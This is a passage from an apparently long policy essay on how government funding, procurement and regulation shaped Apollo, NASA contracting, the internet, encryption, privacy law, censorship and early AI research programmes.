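The Manhattan Project had also paid for rival methods, but it had enough money to finish them and one commander who could compare the results. Soviet planners divided a smaller budget among projects that each needed most of it. Funding several teams reduces risk only if each team gets enough to finish. If a moon rocket costs 10 units, one project with 12 units can succeed, while two projects with six each will both fail.

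### Did Apollo make the economy more productive?

People who call for a new "moonshot", against cancer or towards AGI, often expect it to benefit the wider economy too. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), published in the American Economic Review, tests this expectation with data on American manufacturing from 1947 to 1992.

NASA gave contracts to companies that were already good at relevant work, and some of them would have grown anyway. To separate NASA's effect from that growth, Kantor and Whalley needed a list of space technologies that did not depend on NASA's choices. They told the American Economic Association in an interview, *Technological spillovers* (2025), that they took one from declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies to find where companies had been doing space-related research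 before the race began.

The economists compared places that had more of this early expertise with places that had less, before and after 1958. They also compared the two main space industries, transport equipment and electronics, with other industries in the same places. The 2023 draft covers 19 industries in 86 urban counties. Before 1958, output followed similar trends in both groups of places, which makes it more likely that NASA caused the later difference.

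Employment, output and capital in the favoured industries grew by roughly 35 to 50 percent relative to the others. But each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by only about 30 cents, a multiplier of 0.3. Florida State University, where Kantor works, puts the typical multiplier for government spending at 0.6 to 0.8. Companies got bigger without becoming more productive, and the gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. The effects were not much larger in the late 1980s and early 1990s than during the race.

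Kantor's explanation is that Apollo combined existing ideas and sped up their development but added little fundamental knowledge. Whalley concludes that people should judge such a programme mainly by how much they value completing its mission.

The size of the multiplier is the least certain result. In their 2023 draft, Kantor and Whalley had put it at 1.6, in line with other government spending, and estimated a return to society of 77 percent. Neither version found a gain in productivity, so that finding depends less on how the effects were calculated.

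The study could still have missed a real benefit in several ways. It covers only manufacturing, and it includes NASA's contractors but not its university research or its own laboratories. A comparison between counties also can't detect an invention that helps all of them equally. And the economists measured productivity by revenue. If a factory learns to make twice as many components with the same staff and equipment, but their price halves, its revenue stays the same and its customers get the whole benefit, which is close to what happened with computer chips.

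### Chips, satellites and GPS

Engineers at two private companies, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, invented the integrated circuit, or chip, in 1958 and 1959. Early chips were too expensive for ordinary products, but the builders of missiles and spacecraft needed very small computers and would pay almost any price for them. The economist John Tilton's figures show how much the industry depended on government demand, including purchases by contractors building government equipment.

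| Year | Average price of a chip | Government share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1964 | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1966 | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 37% |

Government purchases funded chip manufacturers while they learned to make chips cheaply, and commercial customers then became most of the market. Apollo mattered most at the start. By one widely quoted estimate, its guidance computer used 60 percent of American chips in 1963, but by 1965 the Minuteman II nuclear missile programme had become the largest buyer. Without Apollo, the Air Force would still have bought chips in large numbers, so chip prices would probably have fallen only slightly later. Without either programme, the delay might have been several years, and even a short delay to modern computing would have been very expensive.

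Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo (2025) cite solar cells as an innovation that spread from the space sector to other industries. Bell Laboratories, a private company's research arm, demonstrated a practical silicon cell in 1954, but satellites were its first substantial market.

NASA played a larger part in weather satellites. It launched the first successful one in 1960, although the design grew out of a proposal for a military reconnaissance satellite. The satellites' value depended on what governments did with the pictures. In 1970 satellites tracked a cyclone towards what is now Bangladesh, but warnings reached too few people and at least 300,000 died. Storms killed far fewer people after the country built shelters and set up a network of volunteers to spread warnings.

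The telephone company AT&T was ready to invest in communications satellites. It developed Telstar, which relayed live television across the Atlantic in 1962, and paid NASA to launch it. NASA then helped develop satellites that stay above one point on the Earth. Companies would probably have built a satellite industry without Apollo, but they needed rockets, which governments had developed as weapons.

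GPS is almost entirely a military product. The US Navy built an earlier navigation system for its missile submarines, and the Defense Department began developing GPS in 1973, after the last Moon landing. In 2019 the research institute RTI International estimated that GPS had brought American businesses and consumers $1.4 trillion more in benefits than older technology could have, which is several times the cost of Apollo in today's money. This makes a strong case that government space spending had large spillovers, mostly because of military buyers.

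### Missiles and lost crews

Military demand also produced the greatest danger, the long-range missile. It can cross the Arctic in about 30 minutes, while a bomber takes hours, so leaders have very little time to recognise a false alarm. The V-2 programme had already shown how much harm a state could do with rockets when nobody could restrain it. Thousands of concentration camp prisoners died making V-2s, probably more people than the missiles killed.

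The missile race was under way before NASA existed, so Apollo did not cause it. Some space technology made that race less dangerous. From 1960, American reconnaissance satellites photographed Soviet bases and revealed far fewer long-range missiles than officials had feared. In the 1970s, each country used satellites to check that the other was keeping to arms control agreements, whereas neither had been able to check compliance on biological weapons.

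People died in the rush to meet political deadlines. In October 1960 a Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad while crews were repairing it under pressure to launch before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. At least 78 people died, and the government hid the cause for almost thirty years.

Schedule pressure also contributed to NASA's accidents, which happened in public. The night before the space shuttle Challenger flew in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the rockets' rubber seals from working. NASA officials challenged the warning, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. A seal failed, and all seven crew members died. NASA had been planning 24 flights a year, though it had never managed more than nine. The presidential commission on the accident found that relying on the shuttle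 for most American launches had created relentless pressure to fly more often.

In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. The investigation board blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam. Managers were working towards a February 2004 deadline for part of the International Space Station, and NASA had distributed a screensaver that counted down to it. The same managers were responsible for schedule and safety, a dual role much like the Atomic Energy Commission's. The board recommended giving safety decisions to engineers who did not answer to the shuttle programme.

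Companies also hurry, as Boeing did when it rushed to match a new Airbus model with its 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. NASA had few ways of learning how dangerous the shuttle was. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, some managers had put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers had put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Even a vehicle that dangerous would have a 74 percent chance of completing its first 20 flights safely, so a good early record is weak evidence that a spacecraft is safe, whether it is public or private.

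### What else could the money have bought?

Apollo cost about $25 billion, or roughly $400 for each American household at the time (about $4,000 in today's money). In most polls during the 1960s, a majority of Americans didn't think it was worth the cost. On the eve of the first landing, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led a protest at the launch site against spending so much on space while people were going hungry.

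The programme also used scarce scientists and engineers. Kantor and Whalley found that inventors moved towards places where space companies were growing, and some of them would presumably have done more useful work otherwise. In 1966 NASA's budget was about twelve times that of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research.

Congress would probably not have given Apollo's money to schools or science. It voted for Apollo because of the Soviet threat, and when it cut NASA's budget by more than half after the space race, basic research received far less than the amount cut. So Apollo probably took more from taxpayers and other employers of engineers than from other public programmes.

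### Two ways for NASA to buy a rocket

NASA has since bought rockets under two kinds of contract, which allows a comparison within one agency. Under a cost-plus contract, NASA pays whatever the work costs plus a fee, so taxpayers bear any overrun. Under a fixed-price contract, the company receives an agreed sum and covers any overrun itself.

In 2006 NASA offered two companies fixed payments for reaching agreed stages in developing cargo ships for the space station. One, Rocketplane Kistler, failed to raise enough private money, so NASA dropped it after paying about $32 million and chose a replacement. The other was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which was close to bankruptcy when NASA gave it a $1.6 billion delivery contract in 2008. SpaceX is therefore a success for government buying as well as for private enterprise.

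NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its independent auditor, found that using SpaceX for cargo had saved between $1.4 billion and $4 billion. The OIG's *NASA's Transition of the Space Launch System to a Commercial Services Contract* (2023) also shows that competition affects prices separately from the type of contract. After the two main American launch companies merged their rocket businesses, the price of their Atlas V rocket rose by about $50 million per launch. When SpaceX began to compete with them, the price fell by about $30 million.

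NASA's own large rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), followed the older model. Congress ordered it in 2010, and it uses engines and boosters derived from the shuttle's. NASA awarded the main contracts without competition, mostly on a cost-plus basis. In 2021 NASA's Office of Inspector General estimated that a complete launch, including the Orion crew capsule, would cost $4.1 billion. It later calculated that one rocket of the upgraded version would cost at least $2.5 billion to produce. Cost control typically made up only 25 percent of the score that decided a contractor's award fee, so companies could overspend heavily and still collect most of the fee.

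Congress also protected the SLS from cheaper rivals. For years it required NASA to use the rocket to launch Europa Clipper, a probe to one of Jupiter's moons, even though NASA had asked to choose the rocket itself, SpaceNews reported. In 2019 auditors estimated that the launch would cost about $726 million on the SLS and $450 million on a commercial rocket, according to Quartz's *Elon Musk's SpaceX saved NASA $500 million*. After Congress dropped the requirement, NASA paid SpaceX $178 million for the launch.

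SpaceX's Falcon Heavy can lift about 64 tonnes to low orbit, while the upgraded SLS would have lifted about 105. Even so, the SLS would have cost roughly $24 million per tonne, more than eight times as much as the Falcon Heavy. However, no commercial rocket has yet sent a crew around the Moon. The SLS did so in April 2026, when it launched four astronauts on the Artemis II mission, and they returned safely.

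In February 2026 NASA cancelled the SLS upgrade and shelved a planned space station near the Moon. The table shows how much the contracts for these projects had grown, alongside those for the two commercial landers meant to take astronauts to the Moon's surface. The figures come from two NASA OIG reports, *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) and *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*.

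| Project | Type of contract | Growth in contract value |
|---|---|---|
| SLS upper stage (Boeing) | Cost-plus | More than 100% |
| SLS stage adapter (Dynetics) | Cost-plus | Nearly 170% |
| SLS launch tower (Bechtel) | Cost-plus | 314% |
| Station living quarters (Northrop Grumman) | Fixed-price, then cost-plus | About 46% |
| Starship lander (SpaceX) | Fixed-price | 6% |
| Blue Moon lander (Blue Origin) | Fixed-price | Less than 1% |

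The contracts alone didn't cause these differences. NASA ordered the launch tower before settling the design of the upper stage it would serve. Government projects don't always overrun, either. Only three of the 18 major NASA projects in development went over budget in the past year, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026), and Orion accounted for almost three quarters of the group's accumulated overruns.

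Fixed-price contracts work badly when nobody yet knows how to build the product. NASA abandoned the fixed price for the station's living quarters in 2024 because running a development project that way had proved too difficult. The Journal of Space Commerce reports that auditors also found a fixed-price contract a poor fit for developing new spacesuits. Both lunar landers are late, and NASA would have no way to rescue a crew stranded on the Moon.

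A flight to test docking with the landers is now due in mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026), and NASA hopes to land astronauts in 2028. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) explains that NASA will choose between the landers after testing them. Keeping two suppliers has already proved useful. Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin's moon landers* (2026) reported that NASA began looking for another way to launch Blue Origin's first lander when the company's rocket exploded.

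NASA has a weaker backup to SpaceX for flights to the space station. *SpaceX's giant rocket may leave NASA in the dust* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that SpaceX is preparing to retire the Dragon capsule, which carries most American astronauts to the station, while it develops the much larger Starship. Starship can't yet carry people. NASA had paid Boeing for a second capsule, but it had so many problems on its first crewed flight in 2024 that NASA sent it back empty and brought the astronauts home in a Dragon.

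## How did governments shape the internet by building it, releasing it and regulating it?

The US government responded to Sputnik in 1958 by setting up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and, a few months later, NASA. ARPA, a small Pentagon office, paid universities and companies for speculative research, including much of the early work on AI. It also funded ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew. ARPANET had no deadline and a tiny budget compared with Apollo's. By 1995, the government had left ARPANET's successor to private companies.

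### From ARPANET to a commercial network

In 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office, needed a separate terminal for each of the research computers he wanted to use. He got about $1 million to start connecting them. Taylor mainly wanted ARPANET to let researchers share expensive machines, though many people believe the Pentagon built it to survive a nuclear war.

A telephone call at the time tied up a line for as long as it lasted. ARPANET's computers instead cut each message into small packets, sent them over shared lines and put them back together at the other end. Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had proposed a similar design for a military network that could survive an attack, but AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, didn't want to build it. AT&T also turned down the working ARPANET when ARPA offered it in the early 1970s. These refusals are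 good evidence that private industry would not have built such a network at the time.

Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn then designed TCP/IP, a set of rules that let separate networks exchange packets. The networks only have to pass packets along, while the computers at each end check that everything has arrived and resend anything missing. Anyone could therefore connect a new network or invent a new service without a central owner's permission. ARPA published the rules and paid for a version that universities could easily add to their computers.

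The National Science Foundation (NSF) took the network beyond the military. In the mid-1980s it began building NSFNET, a backbone that linked regional university networks to each other and to supercomputers. The NSF restricted commercial traffic, so companies started building their own backbones, as NSF officials had intended. In 1991 the commercial networks set up an exchange to pass traffic directly to each other, according to the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*.

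In March 1991 the NSF let companies' research departments use the backbone for open scholarly work, according to the website Living Internet. Further changes followed in 1992, when traffic doubled between January and November. The NSF shut the backbone down in April 1995, having designated four access points where networks could exchange traffic instead. Analysys Mason's *This year marks the 30th anniversary of the fully commercial internet* describes this arrangement as a direct legacy of the handover. The NSF had spent about $58 million on the backbone since 1987, less than 0.25% of the cost of Apollo.

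The government still regulated the telephone companies. From 1968, the Federal Communications Commission made AT&T let customers attach other companies' equipment to its lines, and it later exempted data services from the per-minute fees that long-distance telephone companies paid. Americans could so reach an internet provider for the price of a local call, which often added nothing to their phone bill. Private internet companies grew quickly partly because regulators stopped the telephone companies from blocking them.

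### Why Minitel and OSI lost

France built a successful public network much earlier. In the early 1980s its state telephone company began giving households a free terminal, the Minitel, in place of a paper directory. The company charged for services through telephone bills and passed on a share of the revenue to the businesses that provided them. By the mid-1990s the network had more than six million terminals and 20,000 services, and French people had been buying train tickets and checking bank accounts from home for a decade.

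But the terminals could do little except display text and simple graphics. The telephone company controlled the network that every service ran over, so a business could invent a new dating service but not a new kind of network. Many French households and firms found the Minitel good enough that they saw little reason to switch to the internet in the late 1990s, and in 1997 the prime minister warned that the Minitel was holding the country back. The service closed in 2012.

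France had also funded a more flexible design, a research network called Cyclades, led by the engineer Louis Pouzin. Cyclades relied on the computers at each end to check messages, and Cerf and Kahn borrowed from it. The telephone company preferred its own approach, and the government cut off Cyclades' funding in the late 1970s. Minitel therefore shows the benefits of a state building one service for everyone and the risk of backing one design too early.

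The internet's other government-backed rival was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of standards that would have let any maker's computers communicate. Russell (2013) writes in *The Internet That Wasn't* that the internet as we know it would never have emerged if OSI had gone to plan. Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015) recounts that almost every government favoured OSI and opposed adopting the internet, which officials saw as a non-standard American technology. Even the US government required its agencies to buy OSI products from 1990, but it dropped the requirement five years later.

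OSI's supporters reasonably wanted an international standard that would stop any one company or country from controlling computer networks. But delegates from computer makers, telephone monopolies and governments all had to agree, and they settled some disputes by including incompatible options. Sah and Stiglitz's model predicts this weakness when many layers have to approve an unfamiliar idea. Meanwhile, universities were already using TCP/IP.

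In *OSI* (2013), the network engineer Noel Chiappa argued that this head start mattered as much as the problems with the committees. A network with 1,000 computers has about 500,000 pairs that can communicate, while one with 10,000 has about 50 million. Each new user therefore had good reason to join the larger network, which made it larger still. Light-water reactors had won in much the same way, but TCP/IP also let people add networks and services freely.

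### The law that protects websites from their users' words

In the early 1990s, American websites took a legal risk if they tried to remove offensive posts. According to the US Department of Justice, courts had not held online services liable for defamatory posts they hosted passively, but a service that moderated some posts could be liable for everything its users wrote. In 1995 a New York court applied this rule to Prodigy, an online service that screened its message boards for offensive language.

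Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, proposed a remedy that year, and it became Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act. If someone posts a lie about a neighbour on a website, the neighbour can still sue that person but usually not the site. The law also protects sites that remove material in good faith. It does not cover material that a site has helped to create (Congressional Research Service, *Section 230*, 2024). ITIF (2021), a technology policy institute, lists further exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and sex trafficking.

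Courts soon interpreted the protection broadly. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that mocked the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received a flood of abuse and death threats. He complained that AOL took the posts down too slowly and allowed new ones to appear. In 1997 an appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected the company even after it knew about the posts.

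The Clinton administration also favoured light regulation of online business. Its 1997 *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* held that private companies should lead, that governments should keep rules few and simple, and that industry should mostly regulate its own handling of personal data.

Supporters of Section 230, such as the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, consider it the main legal reason that free speech and innovation flourished online (*Section 230*, 2019). The scale of modern services supports their view. By 2019 people were uploading about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and checking it all would have taken about 90,000 people watching eight hours a day. A company liable for every clip could not have offered such a service.

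It's harder to credit the law with American dominance of the industry. European websites have also been protected from liability for users' posts since 2000, as long as they remove illegal ones once they know about them, but Europe has produced few large internet companies. An Economist article quoted in Techdirt's *intermediary liability* blames decades of over-regulation more generally. American companies also had a huge single-language market and much more venture capital.

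Like the cap on nuclear companies' liability, Section 230 gave companies less to lose if other people got hurt. Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham want to repeal Section 230 after two years so that victims can sue, and Durbin argues that companies have put profits ahead of exploited and abused children (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, 2025).

Lawyers have also found a way around the law by suing over the design of a service instead of its content. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless feeds and videos that play automatically. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive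 damages. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for harming children. Meta is contesting both verdicts and says that nobody can link teenagers' mental health to a single app.

In August an appeals court ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and doesn't give companies immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) strongly criticises the ruling, mainly because it sees the law's real benefit as getting baseless cases dismissed as early as possible. This is a serious concern for small websites, which may not be able to afford a long case even if they would win it. But early dismissals also kept many companies' internal documents out of court, so nobody knows how much harm those companies could have prevented.

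Congress narrowed websites' legal immunity in 2018 by making them liable for promoting prostitution or assisting sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days, and other sites shut down or moved abroad. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office reported that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal provision only once, and that the sites' move abroad had made it harder to gather evidence. The change reduced lawful uses of the internet, and there is little sign that it reduced trafficking.

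### The fight over encryption

The US government left most online business alone but tried hard to control encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a weapon. American companies could generally export only software with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possible combinations. In 1995 a French student used spare computers to break a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days.

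The government tried another approach with the Clipper chip, which it announced in 1993. The NSA designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls strongly, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies. Police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable this access and still use the encryption. Few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned it.

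Officials had good reasons to worry, because strong encryption helps criminals and foreign armies hide their plans, and intelligence from intercepted messages had helped the Allies win the Second World War. Companies answered that the export rules mostly hurt American firms and their customers, since foreign firms were already selling strong encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar argument in 2026, after the NSA reportedly asked them to pause their cryptography research.

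The US government relaxed most of the export rules in 2000, but many websites still supported the weakened encryption for years, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it. Secrecy had also harmed internet security earlier. Cerf later recalled working with the NSA in the 1970s on a secure version of the internet that used classified technology he could not share with his colleagues. In this case government involvement made the public network less safe, while its benefit to intelligence agencies remains mostly secret.

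### Did Europe's privacy law drive out useful apps?

Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required companies to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using Europeans' personal data. Regulators can fine violators up to €20 million or 4 percent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, measured the law's effect on trackers, software that follows people from one website to another. They studied 294 websites from May 2017 to December 2019, comparing European sites with sites outside the law's reach. Tracking rose in both groups, but the European sites ended up with about four fewer trackers each, or about 15 percent fewer, than they would have had without the law. The law worked best against trackers that collect and share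 personal data and had little effect on advertising trackers.

The best-known estimate of the harm is much larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. It found that about a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by 47 percent.

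Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had been removing old and low-quality apps from its store at the time. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar fall in its total.

The claim about disappearing apps is open to a strong objection. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps made in the EU disappeared, as did 38 to 50 percent of those made in six distant countries. Janßen and colleagues take this to mean that the law affected the whole world, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would produce the same pattern. The missing apps also accounted for only about 3 percent of use, so their loss probably did little harm.

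The fall in new apps matters more. Google's clean-up explains it less well, because new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided against launching an app because of the law, and one in seven said they had withdrawn one. This suggests the law did reduce the number of new apps, but probably by less than 47 percent.

Users' losses depend on whether developers can tell which apps will succeed. If they can't, a rule that discourages half of new apps also prevents about half of the future hits, and Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose 32 percent of the value they get from apps. If developers can partly predict success, they drop more of the weak ideas and the loss is about 17.5 percent. Both figures assume that the law caused the whole fall in new apps. A fall of one third would reduce the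 value to users by about a fifth if developers couldn't predict success.

The privacy gains in apps were modest. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location or contacts, fell from about 50 percent before the law to 44 percent afterwards, but it had already been falling. In *Economic research on privacy regulation*, Johnson (2023) reviewed the wider research and found that most studies reported harm to companies, while some found improvements in privacy. The law therefore seems to have reduced both the benefits and the harms of online services. Nobody has a good way to judge which reduction mattered more, because people disagree widely about what their privacy is worth.

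### Filters, surveillance and shutdowns

The Chinese government has gone much further. Traffic between China and the rest of the world passes through a small number of gateways, where state-controlled equipment blocks banned addresses, returns false addresses for banned websites and cuts connections that carry forbidden words. Chinese companies are also responsible for what their users post, the reverse of Section 230, so they employ many censors.

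The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported in 2013 that Chinese censors allowed much harsh criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring crowds onto the streets. The censorship also works even though it doesn't stop everyone. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free tools for getting around the filter, and nearly half never used them. Students read much more foreign news only after the researchers also encouraged them to visit foreign news sites for a while. Many then kept reading it and changed their political views.

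China still gained many of the internet's economic benefits. More than a billion people there use the internet to shop, pay bills and talk to friends, mostly through Chinese companies that the filter has protected from foreign rivals. The state suppressed the uses it feared and encouraged others, which fits the tilt hypothesis better than simple shrinking.

Democracies have used the network for mass surveillance too. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls and obtaining foreigners' messages from companies such as Google and Microsoft. An independent federal board found no case in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation, but it found that collecting foreigners' messages had helped to uncover plots. Congress ended the bulk collection of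 telephone records in 2015.

In Xinjiang, in western China, police combined data from phones, cameras and checkpoints to decide whom to investigate. By most estimates, the authorities detained a million or more people, mainly Uyghurs. The American and Chinese agencies had access to similar technology, but they differed most in what officials could do to people with the information and whether journalists, courts and legislators could stop them.

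Private data collection made some of this surveillance easier. The NSA could get messages from a few large companies because those companies already stored them. A government that lets companies gather personal data freely may therefore increase what states can later learn about people.

The bluntest way to control the internet is to turn it off. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), published by the campaign group Access Now, reports that governments and other groups imposed at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The count includes blocks on single platforms as well as complete blackouts. Conflicts accounted for 125 of the shutdowns and protests for 64. Some authorities also cut access during school exams to prevent cheating.

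Myanmar had 95 shutdowns, the most of any country, and India, although a democracy, came second with 65. A separate count, the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), puts India far ahead of every other country. An aid worker in Myanmar said people ran to underground shelters whenever their phones lost signal, because they had learned that an air strike usually followed. Iran imposed a national blackout in early 2026 while its forces suppressed mass protests, and by mid-February monitors had confirmed 7,002 killings.

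The yearly totals are less reliable than the individual cases. A shutdown in one township counts the same as a national blackout, and the coalition that collects the reports has grown from about 70 organisations to more than 366, so it probably finds more shutdowns. The rise in the total from 304 to 313 could easily reflect better reporting. According to the Indian news site The Wire, the number of countries with shutdowns rose from 28 in 2016 to 52 in 2025. That increase is probably too large to come from better reporting alone.

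### Did the benefits come from government or from its withdrawal?

Nearly every country uses TCP/IP, so the internet offers a rare chance to compare governments while the technology stays much the same. The table gives a rough judgement of how each kind of government involvement changed the internet's benefits and harms.

| Government action | Benefits | Harms | Closest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
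| Funding and releasing the network | Much greater | Greater | Scaling, tilted towards benefit |
| Protecting websites from lawsuits | Greater | Probably greater | Scaling |
| Restricting encryption | Smaller | Probably greater | Tilt towards harm |
| Europe's privacy law | Smaller, by a disputed amount | Somewhat smaller | Shrinking |
| Shutdowns during protests and wars | Smaller | Greater | Tilt towards harm |

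The amplification claim fits best where governments made the internet cheaper or less risky for others to build, and badly where they restricted what people could do.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that history shows state control of communications technology endangers competition, innovation and free speech. Minitel, the Clipper chip and the shutdowns support this, but ARPANET doesn't, because a military agency paid for it after the country's largest telephone company had declined to build anything like it.

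Without public funding, Americans would probably still have had computer networks by the 1990s. CompuServe, Prodigy and AOL were selling online services, but each company decided what its customers could do, and for years customers of one service could not easily send messages to customers of another. The companies would have had some reason to connect their networks eventually, but that might have taken years longer, and the result might have resembled several competing Minitels more than the open internet.

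If the NSF had kept its backbone and its limits on commercial traffic, companies would probably have bypassed it, as they had already begun to do. So the NSF's decision to withdraw mattered less than the earlier decision to fund a network that nobody had to own. Because ARPA had published the rules and given several groups a working version, private companies could take over without buying anything from the government or agreeing on a single owner.

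The withdrawal was not permanent either. Telephone and cable companies need licences and permission to lay lines, so officials can still order them to cut people off. Rosson and Anthonio also counted 14 shutdowns of satellite internet services in 2025, up from four the year before, although satellite internet had once seemed likely to weaken officials' power to do this.

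## What did earlier government AI programmes achieve?

ARPA, the Pentagon agency behind ARPANET, began supporting AI in 1963, according to Everett's *A Protean Technology*. That year J.C.R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran ARPA's computing office, funded a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Unlike Apollo's engineers, AI researchers had no exact test of success, and for decades neither they nor their funders could tell how close they were to a machine that could think.

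### Defence money and the first AI laboratories

Most federal money for AI came from the Defense Department, according to the National Academies. This was normal for American science. In the 1950s, military agencies supplied about 80 percent of all federal research and development money, and MIT and Stanford received a disproportionate share, *Communications of the ACM* reports. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) adds that federal grants provided the vast majority of computing research funds at American universities and paid to train many of the field's students.

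ARPA gave a few laboratories large grants and a lot of freedom. Engineers at the Stanford Research Institute used theirs to build Shakey, a robot that could plan a route around boxes. In 1968 they published the search method they had devised for Shakey, and video games and route planners still use versions of it. Companies were less patient than ARPA. IBM's researchers had written some of the first programs that could play draughts and prove geometry theorems, but the company largely dropped AI around 1960, partly because customers found the idea of thinking machines threatening. Without Pentagon funding, American AI would probably have developed more slowly.

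Relying on one main funder also made the field fragile. In 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for research with no direct link to a military purpose, and ARPA began to ask for quicker results. By 1976 one of its projects had produced a program that met the target of recognising about 1,000 spoken words, but it only worked on sentences with a rigid grammar. The agency then stopped funding speech research for several years.

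British researchers fared worse. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. Lighthill was an expert on fluid dynamics and had never worked on AI. He concluded that no part of the field had yet produced the major impact its researchers had promised. His main technical objection was that the number of possibilities a program must consider grows explosively as problems get larger. A chess player has about 35 possible moves in a typical position, so a program that looks ten turns ahead faces about 2.8 quadrillion sequences.

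The council published the report in 1973, together with some opposing views, and the government then ended support for AI at most British universities. Lighthill was right about the methods of the time, but he underestimated how much the problem would shrink with better methods and cheaper computing. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by examining about 200 million positions a second.

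The cuts hit a strong group at Edinburgh, where researchers had built a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. Geoffrey Hinton, then a doctoral student there, later struggled to find funding in Britain and left for the United States, where he helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI. Britain's loss is hard to measure because American funding fell in the same years. Still, the episode shows the risk of letting one reviewer's judgement decide a field's future in a whole country.

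### Japan's challenge and two responses

By 1980 AI researchers had developed expert systems, which companies wanted. These programs apply hundreds or thousands of "if-then" rules, which programmers write after interviewing human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used one to check customers' orders and reportedly saved tens of millions of dollars a year.

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason, translate and hold a conversation. American officials saw it as a challenge like Sputnik, and in 1983 DARPA (formerly ARPA) responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. Japan had invited Britain to join its project, but the British government set up its own, the Alvey programme.

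| Programme | Years | Budget | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | About ¥50 billion ($400 million) | Computers that reason and converse | Working parallel computers that almost nobody bought |
| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Machine intelligence, shown in three military systems | No general machine intelligence, but several useful technologies |
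| Alvey (UK) | 1984–1990 | About £350 million, of which £200 million was public | A stronger British computer industry | Closer ties between universities and firms, little commercial gain |

The Japanese project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. If Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Cara's father, for example, the computer can infer that Anna is Cara's grandmother. A computer can in principle make many such inferences at once, so the project's engineers designed special machines with hundreds of processors and a new programming language for them.

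DARPA's managers promised the armed forces a vehicle that could drive itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage a battle. They also paid for the faster chips, parallel computers and expert systems that these would need. In *Strategic Computing*, a history of the programme, Roland and Shiman (2002) call one of its two founders, Robert Kahn, a "visionary" and the other, DARPA's director Robert Cooper, a "salesman". Kahn, who had co-designed the internet's TCP/IP protocols, wanted to advance computing broadly, while Cooper thought Congress would pay only for machines it could picture.

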